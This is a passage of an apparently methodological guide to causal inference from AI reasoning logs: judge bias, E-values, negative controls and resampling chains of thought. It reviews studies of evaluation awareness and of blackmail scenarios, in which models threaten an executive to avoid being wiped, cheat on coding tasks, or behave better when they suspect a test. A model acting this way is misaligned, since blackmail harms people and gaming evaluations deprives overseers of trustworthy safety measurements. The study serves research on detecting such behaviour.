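Software can select runs in the same way. Some systems generate several complete responses and keep the one with the highest score. The score depends on the whole response, so among the kept responses, the draw of an early sentence is no longer independent of later draws.

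### Judges who know how the run ended

A log may contain thousands of runs, and researchers often use a language model to label them. If the labeling model reads a run's ending before labeling its reasoning, the ending can bias the labels and make the reasoning appear to affect the outcome when it doesn't.

Suppose that 30% of 1,000 comparable runs end in misconduct. Half the runs contain an ambiguous remark that the situation seems contrived, and the remark has no effect on the outcome. The judge counts 80% of these remarks as awareness of a test when the run ends well but only 40% when it ends badly, perhaps because a model that misbehaves seems unlikely to have thought it was being watched. Misconduct then appears in 18% of the runs labeled as aware (60 of 340) and 36% of the rest (240 of 660).

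If the text after a sentence influences how a judge labels it, collecting more data won't remove the bias. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a judge favors long responses, judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise. Researchers can prevent the bias from later text by showing the judge nothing after the sentence it is labeling. They can also attach different endings to the same reasoning and check whether the labels change. This is an experiment on the judge, so it works even if the original model is no longer available.

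### Beliefs that the prefix has already fixed

The software samples a model's words at random, but the network computes the internal state that precedes them from the prefix by fixed arithmetic, apart from tiny numerical differences between servers. If that state amounts to a belief that the situation is a test, then every run with the same prefix has that belief, so there are no runs with the same prefix and a different belief to compare them with.

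Weighting cannot separate the two, because the probability of the belief given the prefix is always 1 or 0. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes between treatments that are rare in some group by chance and treatments that are impossible there. People born without a uterus, for example, cannot have a hysterectomy, so its effect on them is undefined. More data can solve the problem only when the treatment is rare by chance.

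*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* uses a small example to show how little can be learned from the data in such a case. A starting value L is 0 or 1, and a treatment A adds 1 to it, so the outcome is L + A. In the observed data, nobody gets the treatment, so A is always 0. The correct formula fits these data perfectly, but so does one that gives L for untreated people and 0 for treated people. The two formulas differ only in the outcomes they predict for treated people.

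An analyst could instead compare runs with different prefixes, but those runs would differ in more than the belief. If an agent finds a folder named "benchmark", the name may lead it to conclude that it is in a test, but it might also make the agent treat the files as less important, whatever it believes about testing. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) addresses a related problem, in which the text an analyst wants to adjust for also contains the attribute under study, and gives conditions under which an estimate is still possible. To apply this approach to a belief, an analyst would have to assume that some of the prefix affects the outcome only through the belief, which they could not confirm from a log.

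### How strong a missing cause would have to be

When an analyst suspects that a log omits a common cause, the E-value indicates how strong that cause would need to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced it for medical studies. It is the smallest risk ratio that the missing cause would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to account for the whole observed association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

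E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, misconduct is 42 / 18 = 2.33 times as common without the sentence, so the E-value is 2.33 + √(2.33 × 1.33), or about 4.1. To account for chance, we can also compute the E-value for the lower limit of the ratio's 95% confidence interval. That limit is about 1.9, and its E-value is 3.2.

Here the missing cause is known to be the bold opening. Bold openings are four times as common in runs without the sentence (80% against 20%), and misconduct is five times as common after a bold opening. The first ratio is slightly below 4.1, but the second is high enough that together they account for the entire association.

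An E-value of 4.1 might be reassuring in a medical study that had already adjusted for the main risk factors. It should be less reassuring for transcripts, because earlier reasoning can very strongly influence both the next sentence and the final action. In the interview study by Macar and colleagues, for example, the reasoning had often determined the verdict before the model stated it.

Analysts can also miscalculate the E-value. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that a ratio below 1 must first be inverted, and that an odds ratio needs a correction when the outcome occurs in 15% of cases or more. The recommended correction is to take the square root of the odds ratio. The odds ratio in the example is 3.3, which gives an E-value of about 6 without the correction and about 3 with it.

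The E-value does not show whether an unmeasured confounder exists, and its formula does not account for biased judges or selective archives. Reporting it at least makes analysts address unmeasured confounding. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) cites a survey in which 52 of 69 journal papers did not discuss the issue at all.

### Looking for effects that cannot exist

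A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero, like the placebo tests on LaLonde's data. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes one from flu vaccine research. Vaccinated older people went to the hospital less often than unvaccinated ones during the flu season, which suggested the vaccine worked very well. But the difference was almost the same before the season began, when a flu vaccine could not have prevented much. Much of the apparent benefit probably came from differences in health between the two groups.

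Transcripts contain many controls of this kind, because a sentence cannot affect anything that happened before it. Suppose that, before the point where "this is a test" might appear, the agent reads a colleague's private emails in 20% of cautious runs and 60% of bold ones. Then it will have read them in 28% of the runs with the sentence and 52% of the runs without it. The sentence cannot have caused this difference, so the two groups must have differed already. After weighting, the figure is 40% in both groups, which is some evidence that the weights work.

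Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set two conditions for a useful control outcome. The treatment must not affect it, and it must share the sources of bias that worry the researcher. Reading private emails meets the second condition because it also reflects how boldly the agent began the run. The agent's choice of file format probably doesn't meet it, so finding no difference in file formats would be weak evidence against bias.

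Bots and colleagues also describe a method that uses many controls to estimate how large false effects tend to be. The paper that introduced the method used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. An analyst of transcripts could take 50 stock phrases that seem unlikely to influence misconduct and calculate a risk ratio for each. If many of these ratios were as far from 1 as the ratio for "this is a test", the original finding would be unremarkable. The analyst would need to choose the phrases carefully, because everything a model has written is part of its input and might affect what it does.

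A negative control can also mislead. According to *Negative controls*, a false effect may come from measurement error or selection instead of a missing common cause, and two opposite biases can cancel out and go undetected.

### Changes that happen on a known date

Sometimes a company changes one part of a system for reasons unrelated to how particular runs are going. If the date is known, the change can serve as a natural experiment.

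Suppose an operator deletes a line about possible testing from an agent's standing instructions, and the rate of misconduct falls from 6% in the month before to 3% in the month after. Users may have begun asking for different things at the same time. A similar agent that kept the line gives some idea of how much would have changed anyway. If its rate fell from 5% to 4%, the estimated effect of deleting the line is

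(3% − 6%) − (4% − 5%) = −2 percentage points

This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the deletion. The analyst can check whether they did in earlier months and whether the operator changed anything else that week.

The result is an effect of the instruction, not of what the model wrote. Deleting the instruction would be a poor instrument for the sentence "this is a test", because the model reads the instruction and may respond to it without writing the sentence.

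Replacing the model is a less informative change, because the new version may differ from the old one in every respect. A gradual release is better if the company randomly chooses which users get the new version first. The log then contains a randomized experiment, as long as someone recorded the assignments.

### Comparing log estimates with interventions

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on the same data in *RATE*. They wanted to know how much a property of a response, such as its length, affects the score a reward model gives it. Developers use these scores to train language models to produce better responses. The simple method compares the average scores of responses with and without the property, much as an analyst might compare runs with and without a sentence.

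For their intervention, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each response to change only the property, but it also tended to correct spelling. They therefore had it rewrite each rewrite to restore the original property, then compared the two rewritten versions. Both had corrected spelling, so the effect of the corrections on the score canceled out.

They tested this on movie reviews, using a property that should not matter: whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would therefore have made the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. As they added more typos, the estimates from the simple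 comparison and the single rewrite became more misleading, while the estimate from the double rewrite correctly stayed near zero.

For reward models in actual use, the simple comparison gave much larger estimates than the double rewrite for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mostly an artifact of simple comparisons. One of the models was designed to reduce this preference, and its measured improvement over an earlier model was smaller with the double rewrite.

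The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the property's effect. It is easier to apply to reward models than to agents, because a reward model scores a finished text, whereas changing a sentence in an agent's run may change everything that follows.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) makes a similar comparison for people who read a model's reasoning. The researchers removed earlier sentences one at a time, had the model regenerate a later sentence, and recorded whether its meaning changed. They then compared these measured dependencies between sentences with what readers inferred from the text. As the title indicates, the readers' inferences were wrong. Neither study tests weighted estimates from agent logs, so they are better evidence against simple comparisons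 and unaided reading than for weighting.

### When nobody can run the experiment

Deployment records often cover situations that researchers cannot repeat, such as conversations with real users, but they also contain confounders. Frauen and colleagues describe systems that send harder questions to larger models, which can make the larger models look worse. In other systems, users choose the model themselves, and someone who likes concise prose may both pick a concise model and rate it highly.

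Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine a large log of which models users chose with a small trial that assigns models at random. They also run each model again on stored inputs to see what it would have written. They prove that, under their assumptions, the trial and the new outputs are enough to determine how well each model would perform. The log can make the estimate more precise, but the comparison is valid without it. They tested six ways of combining the data, and none was best in every case. The proof covers single responses but not long conversations, in which users react to what the model has already written.

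Once a model is retired, nobody can run even a small experiment on it or recompute the probabilities needed for weighting. An analyst can still use negative controls, E-values and any dated changes in the records. If a closed model is still available, researchers can run it again from the prompt, but they may be unable to see its full reasoning or restart it partway through a transcript.

When the model still exists, the strongest reason to use a log is to study rare events. If a certain kind of misconduct occurs once in 50,000 runs, there is a 98% chance that 1,000 new runs will contain no cases. A company with 10 million stored runs would have about 200 cases. Its analysts could compare them with a random sample of ordinary runs, as in a case-control study, and then restart a few of the 200 just before the misconduct to test the most likely causes.

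Companies can store the full prefix, the sampling settings and the probability of each token the model wrote along with the text, so that analysts can calculate weights for exact wordings after a model has been retired. Chatzi and colleagues also store the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes only a few integers in common software, so that they can reuse the same random draws after an edit.

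## Changing the written reasoning and sampling again

If researchers still have access to a model that can continue from partly written reasoning, they can create the comparison they need instead of searching a log for it. They cut off a chain of thought at some point, change what comes next, and sample as many continuations as their compute budget allows.

### Measuring the importance of one sentence

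Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much a sentence matters to the final answer. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a sentence S in a chain of thought and cut the text just before it.
2. Sample 100 continuations from the cut. In each one, the model writes some sentence T where S used to be and carries on to an answer.
3. Put S back and sample 100 continuations after it.
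4. From the first set, keep only the continuations in which T differs in meaning from S.
5. Compare the answers in the two sets.

Without the fourth step, the researchers would often be comparing S with a near copy of S. To compare meanings, they use software that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar sentences similar lists. They count two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median in the dataset. This test is rough and might treat "I should warn him" and "I should threaten him" as alike.

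They call the result counterfactual importance:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

A is the answer when S is present, A′ is the answer when the model continues from the cut, and T ≉ S means that T differs in meaning from S. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible answer a, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It then averages these logarithms, weighting them by the first set:

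D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

Suppose a model makes a threat in 50% of continuations without S and in 60% with it. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4), or about 0.02.

| Threats without S | Threats with S | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 0.0008 |
| 50% | 54% | 0.003 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.51 |

The divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so small effects produce tiny values. Because it is never negative, chance differences push estimates upward. Two sets of 100 continuations with the same true rate of 50% would have an average estimated divergence of about 0.01.

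Bogdan and colleagues applied the procedure to ten hard math questions that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They found that sentences making a plan or expressing doubt mattered more than those recalling facts or doing calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, had made calculations look most important. The results differ because a plan can make the later calculations almost inevitable, but forcing an answer straight after the plan stops the model before it can do them.

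One question asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with 20, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three binary digits instead of four. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal this rise, because it has not yet done the conversion.

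### The direction of an effect

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that the KL divergence has no direction. A sentence that lowered threats from 50% to 40% would score 0.02, the same as one that raised them to 60%. The score can also rise because probability moves between answers that are irrelevant to the researcher's question. Du and colleagues instead use the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

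advantage = P(outcome | prefix + S) − P(outcome | prefix)

The second term includes continuations in which the model writes S, or something equivalent, anyway. If it does so with probability q, and equivalent sentences have the same effect, then

advantage = (1 − q) × [P(outcome | S) − P(outcome | a different sentence)]

Suppose a model solves a problem whenever it writes a certain step and never solves it otherwise, and it writes the step 95% of the time. The success rate is 100 percentage points higher with the step than without it, but the step's advantage is only 5 points. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to find the moments when a run changes course. A researcher who wants to know whether the answer depended on the step needs the 100-point difference.

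Such moments are rare. In math solutions by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, fewer than 2% of steps clearly changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. They are also hard to recognize from the text. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, the chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps, and the best scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed.

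### Content that comes back after removal

When researchers cut a sentence, the model still has the prompt and the earlier reasoning that led to that sentence, so it may write the same idea a few sentences later. Many of the continuations meant to lack the idea then contain it, and the comparison understates the idea's effect.

Macar and colleagues dealt with this problem in their study of blackmail, in which four open reasoning models played an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that the company would wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers sampled 100 continuations for each sentence in the 20 blackmail runs from each model. Another language model sorted the sentences by function, such as identifying leverage, making a plan or stating a wish to survive. It also sorted the responses into six types, from accepting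 the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Their "resilience" score counts how many rounds of resampling an idea survives. They resample from the chosen sentence and search the new text for its closest match. If the match is close enough, they resample from that point, repeating the process until no match is close enough or they reach a limit. Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds.

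A second measure, "counterfactual++", uses the same formula as counterfactual importance but keeps only continuations in which the removed sentence's idea never returns. All types of sentence looked about equally important on the ordinary measure, but on this one plan-making sentences mattered more, and self-preservation sentences had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Divergences this small mean that removing the self-preservation sentences changed the rate of any type of response by at most about 4 percentage points on average.

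Selecting continuations by what the model wrote later can create false effects. Suppose that removing a remark about survival has no effect, and half of the continuations turn hostile with or without it. Hostile continuations mention survival later 80% of the time and end in blackmail 80% of the time. For the other continuations, both rates are 20%. Blackmail then occurs in 50% of all continuations but in only 32% of those that never mention survival again. The remark would falsely appear to have an effect, with a divergence of about 0.07.

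This bias usually makes an idea look more important, so it probably doesn't explain the tiny values for self-preservation. It is more of a problem for the result about plans. A continuation that never includes a plan to threaten the executive will rarely end in a threat, because forming the plan is part of carrying it out.

### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

Researchers can also insert a sentence and see whether it changes the outcome. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative or otherwise made the model pause. They compared three off-policy sources with one on-policy source. The off-policy sentences came from the researchers themselves, from other models, and from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled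 many possible next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

Off-policy insertions changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The researchers also recorded what happened in the text immediately around each insertion and repeated this part of the study with math problems.

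| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Math: no effect | Math: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

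In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences led to a new plan almost as often as resampled ones, but they rarely changed the outcome. The model may have briefly adopted the new plan and then returned to its earlier one. Someone who tested only handwritten sentences might conclude that the reasoning doesn't influence what the model does, when the model had ignored or overridden text that didn't fit.

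The resampled sentences also differed in content. One, "However, that's speculative", responded to a specific idea in the previous sentence, while a typical borrowed sentence, "But I'm not sure", could refer to anything. Some of the advantage of resampling may therefore come from more relevant objections, and a researcher could test this by handwriting equally specific ones. In math, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones, which is another reason for caution. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in math depend less on context.

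On-policy text is the right choice for finding out what the model's own reasoning does, but off-policy text is more realistic for testing how a model responds to text it did not write. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, point out that deployed models often continue from such text, such as a faulty tool result or a passage planted by an attacker. Researchers testing this should insert the text as it would appear in deployment.

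### How models recover from edits

Several studies from 2026 examine what models do after their reasoning is edited. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit at five points in the reasoning of nine open models. The edits included false facts, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a correct step written by another model. The models usually still reached the right answer, but they failed more often when the edit came early or the model was small. The study used only problems that all nine models could solve, so models may recover less often on harder ones.

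In unedited reasoning, about 15% of the models' sentences expressed doubt. The rate jumped right after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. For example, when a passage about the American Civil War was inserted into its reasoning about a number puzzle, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and went back to the puzzle. Even a correct step from another model could prompt a "Wait", so an off-policy edit may make a model check its work regardless of the edit's content.

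By contrast, rewording the reasoning without changing its content removed many expressions of doubt, and the model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in fewer than 8% of sentences. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. A researcher who rewrites a passage to remove one idea may therefore change the outcome by changing the tone. Rewording the passage while keeping the idea would be a useful control.

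Models can also recover from an inserted error without writing a correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning on school math problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the correct final answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not just solving the problem again.

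In the same study's unedited runs, these models rarely recovered from their own mistakes in this way. When their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was correct about 7% to 11% of the time. An inserted error may therefore influence the final answer less than a similar error the model made itself. However, problem difficulty confounds the comparison, because models make their own errors mostly on problems they find hard, while the researchers also inserted errors into easy problems.

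Jia and Mu found that changing a reasoning step led to wrong answers much more often on harder tasks. They changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer and had the model continue from there. For Gemma-2-9B, the change led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school math, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The math edits were of a different kind from the others, so they also tested the same kind of edit on easy and hard tasks. Changed numbers led to wrong answers about 16 times as often on hard arithmetic as on school math. A model trained specifically to reason was less likely to follow the errors.

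The experiment supports the claim that the model did not rely on the altered step. It does not establish the paper's broader conclusion that models ignore their written reasoning on easy tasks, because the model could still have used the correct steps before the edit and any new ones it wrote afterward.

Models might also respond differently because they realize that someone has tampered with their reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found little sign of this in four open models. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance at telling whether their reasoning had been changed, and with a warning they usually did only slightly better. When told that one step was an irrelevant insertion, they found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one test, but they almost never found a reworded or missing step. Models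 therefore seem to react to text that looks out of place without recognizing it as an edit. The researchers could not test closed models, which may be better at detecting changes.

### Moving reasoning from a hinted question to an unhinted one

Researchers can also keep the reasoning and change the prompt before it. Macar and colleagues took chains of thought from questions with a hint and placed them after the same questions without the hint. They showed that the text can mediate the hint's effect on the answer even if it never mentions the hint. The experiment used one chain of thought for each of 40 questions on which the hint had raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 points. They added each chain one sentence at a time and sampled 100 answers after each addition.

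The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. A monitor that searches for one false statement could miss this bias.

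The part of the hint's effect that passes through the text is

P(hinted answer | no hint, text written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, text written without it)

If the hint raises the rate of an answer from 20% to 60%, and moving the text alone into a prompt without the hint raises it to 50%, then 30 of the 40 points pass through the text. The experiment can't estimate this share, because the researchers chose chains that had ended in the hinted answer. Almost any argument for option B will make a model more likely to choose B, whether or not a hint prompted the argument. To measure the share, they would need to move a random sample of hinted chains, including those that ended in other answers.

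Du and colleagues found a different pattern when they left the hint in place. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge who was at fault in everyday conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its final answer. With a hint, only 15% did, because the model was often certain to give the hinted answer from the start. This does not contradict the gradual rise in the other study, because here the model still had access to the hint in each new continuation and could reach the hinted answer whatever the earlier reasoning contained.

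### Sampling once from each sentence

Sampling 100 continuations for every sentence takes a lot of compute. In their résumé study, Macar and colleagues instead generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and each type of name, and sampled only one continuation from every sentence. They then sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 groups by meaning and measured a group's effect as the average change in the rate of "yes" decisions from just before its sentences to just after them.

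A single yes or no answer provides almost no information about one sentence, but the average over a large group can be informative. With 2,000 sentences in a group, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate made the model up to 7.5 points more likely to say yes. For one résumé, a mention that the candidate was bilingual made a yes 5.9 points less likely. Many of the other reported effects are only 1 or 2 points and could be due to chance. The neutral sentence "The candidate is John Smith" seemed to lower the rate of yes answers by 2.6 points for one résumé and raise it by 1.5 for another.

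The researchers then compared applicants with names typical of Black women and white men. Sentences that favored a yes tended to be more common for the group the model favored, although the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between the two groups. That figure is weaker evidence than the resampling results because the researchers did not assign the sentences, so earlier reasoning could confound the link between a sentence and the decision. The total gap is still a causal effect, since they assigned the names.

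### Whether a motive can act without being written

The blackmail results suggest that sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" have little influence on what these models do. Inserting such sentences also had almost no effect, whether they were off-policy or resampled. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences are rationalizations, and treat the result as some evidence against a role for self-preservation. They argue that a model in a complex situation often has to write down its goals to use them, so if writing about survival doesn't change its behavior, survival may not be an important goal.

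This inference has two problems. First, every continuation started from a prompt that announced the wipe and told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. If that prompt produced a motive to survive, the motive was present with or without the sentence. Second, other sentences could express the motive. One of the study's examples of plan-making is a plan to threaten the executive unless he cancels the wipe, which only makes sense if the model is trying to prevent the wipe. Removing general statements about survival would leave that purpose in place.

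The strongest objection is that a motive could act through the model's activations without appearing in the text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found evidence that something similar can happen in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and recorded its activations as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they took the average activations and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave them a pattern they could strengthen or weaken by steering.

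Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports experiments with these patterns in similar blackmail scenarios. An early, unreleased version of the model chose blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. In coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often. In some of these cases, its reasoning remained composed and showed no sign of desperation.

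This shows that a state resembling a motive can affect behavior without appearing in the reasoning, but not that self-preservation caused the blackmail in the four models that Macar and colleagues studied. Desperation differs from a wish to survive, and artificially strengthening a state may have effects that the state doesn't have at its usual level.

A more direct test would change the state and the sentence separately. Researchers would first find a pattern associated with self-preservation in the model under study, then sample continuations with the pattern left alone or suppressed, and with the sentence about survival kept or replaced. The table gives invented results for such an experiment.

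| Rate of blackmail | Sentence present | Sentence replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern left alone | 40% | 38% |
| Pattern suppressed | 15% | 14% |

These results would suggest that the state matters and the sentence does not. If all four rates were close to 40% and the suppression had worked, the state would probably matter little too. The researchers would also need to suppress unrelated patterns by the same amount, since any large disturbance might make a model less able to carry out a plan. They should remove the pattern throughout the reasoning, because the model could otherwise form the same motive again from the emails.

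Researchers without access to activations can change the facts that would give rise to the motive. For example, *SurvAIval* (2026) defines eight pressures that might increase self-preservation, such as the stakes and the consequences of being seen to resist, each with a high and a low setting. Changing a setting could alter a motive whether or not the model writes about that motive, but it also gives the model different facts to reason about.

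## Does saying "this is a test" change what a model does?

Developers test models for dangerous behavior before releasing them. If a model behaves well only because it has detected the test, it will look safer than it is. Many models sometimes write remarks such as "the user might be testing me" in their reasoning. Researchers call this verbalized evaluation awareness. They have counted these remarks in logs and have also inserted and removed them, so we can compare the results of the two methods.

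### The 2025 blackmail experiment

In 2025, Anthropic tested models in much the same blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues used. In one version, the researchers added an instruction for Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before going on. They ran this version 500 times.

| What the model stated | Runs | Ended in blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is real | 107 (21.4%) | 55.1% |
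| The scenario is an evaluation | 324 (64.8%) | 6.5% |
| Neither | 69 (13.8%) | Not given |

The gap is 49 percentage points, with an interval of about 39 to 58, so chance cannot explain it. The prompt can't explain it either, because it was the same in every run. But the statements were not assigned at random, so the model's earlier reasoning could have affected both the statement and the decision. In some runs, that reasoning may have covered how conveniently the affair and the shutdown coincided, which could lead the model both to call the scenario a test and to treat the affair as possible bait. In other runs, the model may have leaned toward blackmail before calling the scenario real.

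The comparison is still better than most. The notice included an instruction to settle the question first, so there was probably little earlier reasoning to act as a confounder. The E-value is about 16, so a hidden cause would have to be very strong to explain away the result. Researchers could measure the statement's effect by inserting each verdict at the point where the model gives its own and comparing what follows.

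The notice itself is the experiment's one real intervention. Without it, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when the company was also abandoning the model's assigned goal. With it, the rate was at most 30%, counting every run in the "neither" group as blackmail. The notice therefore seems to have prevented a lot of blackmail, but it could have done so by raising the possibility of a test or by making the model deliberate more carefully.

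Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a scenario is real, because only the runs in which the model called it real came anywhere near the usual rate of blackmail. But the rate in those runs was 55%, well below the usual 86%, so the notice may also have had some other effect. Anthropic cautions that it cannot be sure of these conclusions, since a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior.

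### Three designs and eight models

In 2026, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff studied how remarks about testing in a model's reasoning affect its behavior. They tested eight open models, including Qwen3-32B, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering harmful requests, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They used three methods to compare reasoning with and without these remarks.

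- Natural split. They ran each prompt ten times, sorted the runs by whether the model mentioned testing, and took the most common answer in each group.
- Insertion. They added a remark about testing to reasoning that had none, either at the start or about a third of the way through, and let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted sentences in which the model reflected on its own thinking without mentioning evaluation.
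- Removal. They cut the reasoning just before the first remark and resampled until the model finished without making one, for up to 20 attempts. For comparison, they resampled from just after the remark.

They measured effects with Cohen's ω, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

| Design | Effect, all models combined |
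|---|---|
| Natural split | Up to 0.31, mainly on harmful requests; answers shifted by at most 3.7 points |
| Insertion a third of the way through | Up to 0.06 |
| Insertion at the start | 0.27 on political opinions, where noncommittal answers rose by 11.3 points |
| Removal | Up to 0.12 |

The same kind of insertion had an effect of only 0.01 on political opinions when it came a third of the way through. The researchers conclude that models settle on an answer early and mention testing afterward. That would explain why late insertions do little, but it also means a remark can matter before the model has settled.

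The combined figures hide differences between models. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on harmful requests, and the effect was below 0.08 for every other model. On political opinions, GPT-OSS-120b gave left-leaning answers 26.1 points more often after an insertion, while the other models that changed became more noncommittal. These shifts partly cancel out in the average.

Some features of the study could make effects look smaller than they are. The models already rarely gave harmful answers, so a remark could not make them much safer. In the natural split, a rise in refusals from 60% to 90% would usually leave the most common answer unchanged. The researchers also inserted a few general sentences they had written themselves, and Macar and colleagues found that handwritten text can have much less effect than text the model might have produced. The removal design avoids that problem,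 but models often returned to the subject until they reached the limit of 20 attempts. Reasoning that stays free of such remarks may come from runs in which the model was less suspicious anyway.

### Studies that found larger effects

Aranguri and Bloom reached a different conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire. They took Kimi K2.5's reasoning on requests from FORTRESS, a benchmark of harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards, and sampled continuations from just before and just after remarks about testing. The model refused more of the requests when it continued from after the remarks, according to a later summary by Aranguri in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*.

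The same study compared logged runs on a wider range of benchmarks. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that 3–6% of runs contained a remark and that refusals were 3 to 18 points more common in those runs. Even if the remarks caused the whole difference, they would raise a model's overall refusal rate by only about 1 point (6% of 18). The increase would be larger on benchmarks where more runs contain a remark.

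Comparisons across prompts can exaggerate the effect, because a model would often refuse the prompts that look like tests anyway. Comparing runs of the same prompt removes this confounder. Aranguri's later work suggests that same-prompt comparisons may be fairly trustworthy for Kimi K2.5. He calculated how likely the model was to write "The user might be testing" after each sentence of its reasoning, and took the highest value in each run. Whether the prompt led to a remark about testing in any of 100 runs explained 24.9% of the variation in these values, while whether the particular run contained such a remark explained only 0.4%.

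Runs that contained a remark had therefore been hardly more likely to produce a remark than other runs, almost as if the remarks had been assigned at random. The evidence is limited because only 13.3% of the model's remarks began with that phrase.

### Being tested on ability or on safety

A model's refusal rate can also vary with what it says the user is testing. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) distinguished remarks that the user is testing what the model can do (capability remarks) from remarks that the user is testing what it is willing to do (safety remarks). They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 FORTRESS prompts that had produced many such remarks. The model refused in 34.7% of runs with neither kind of remark, 42.6% of runs with only capability remarks, and 79.8% of runs with only safety remarks.

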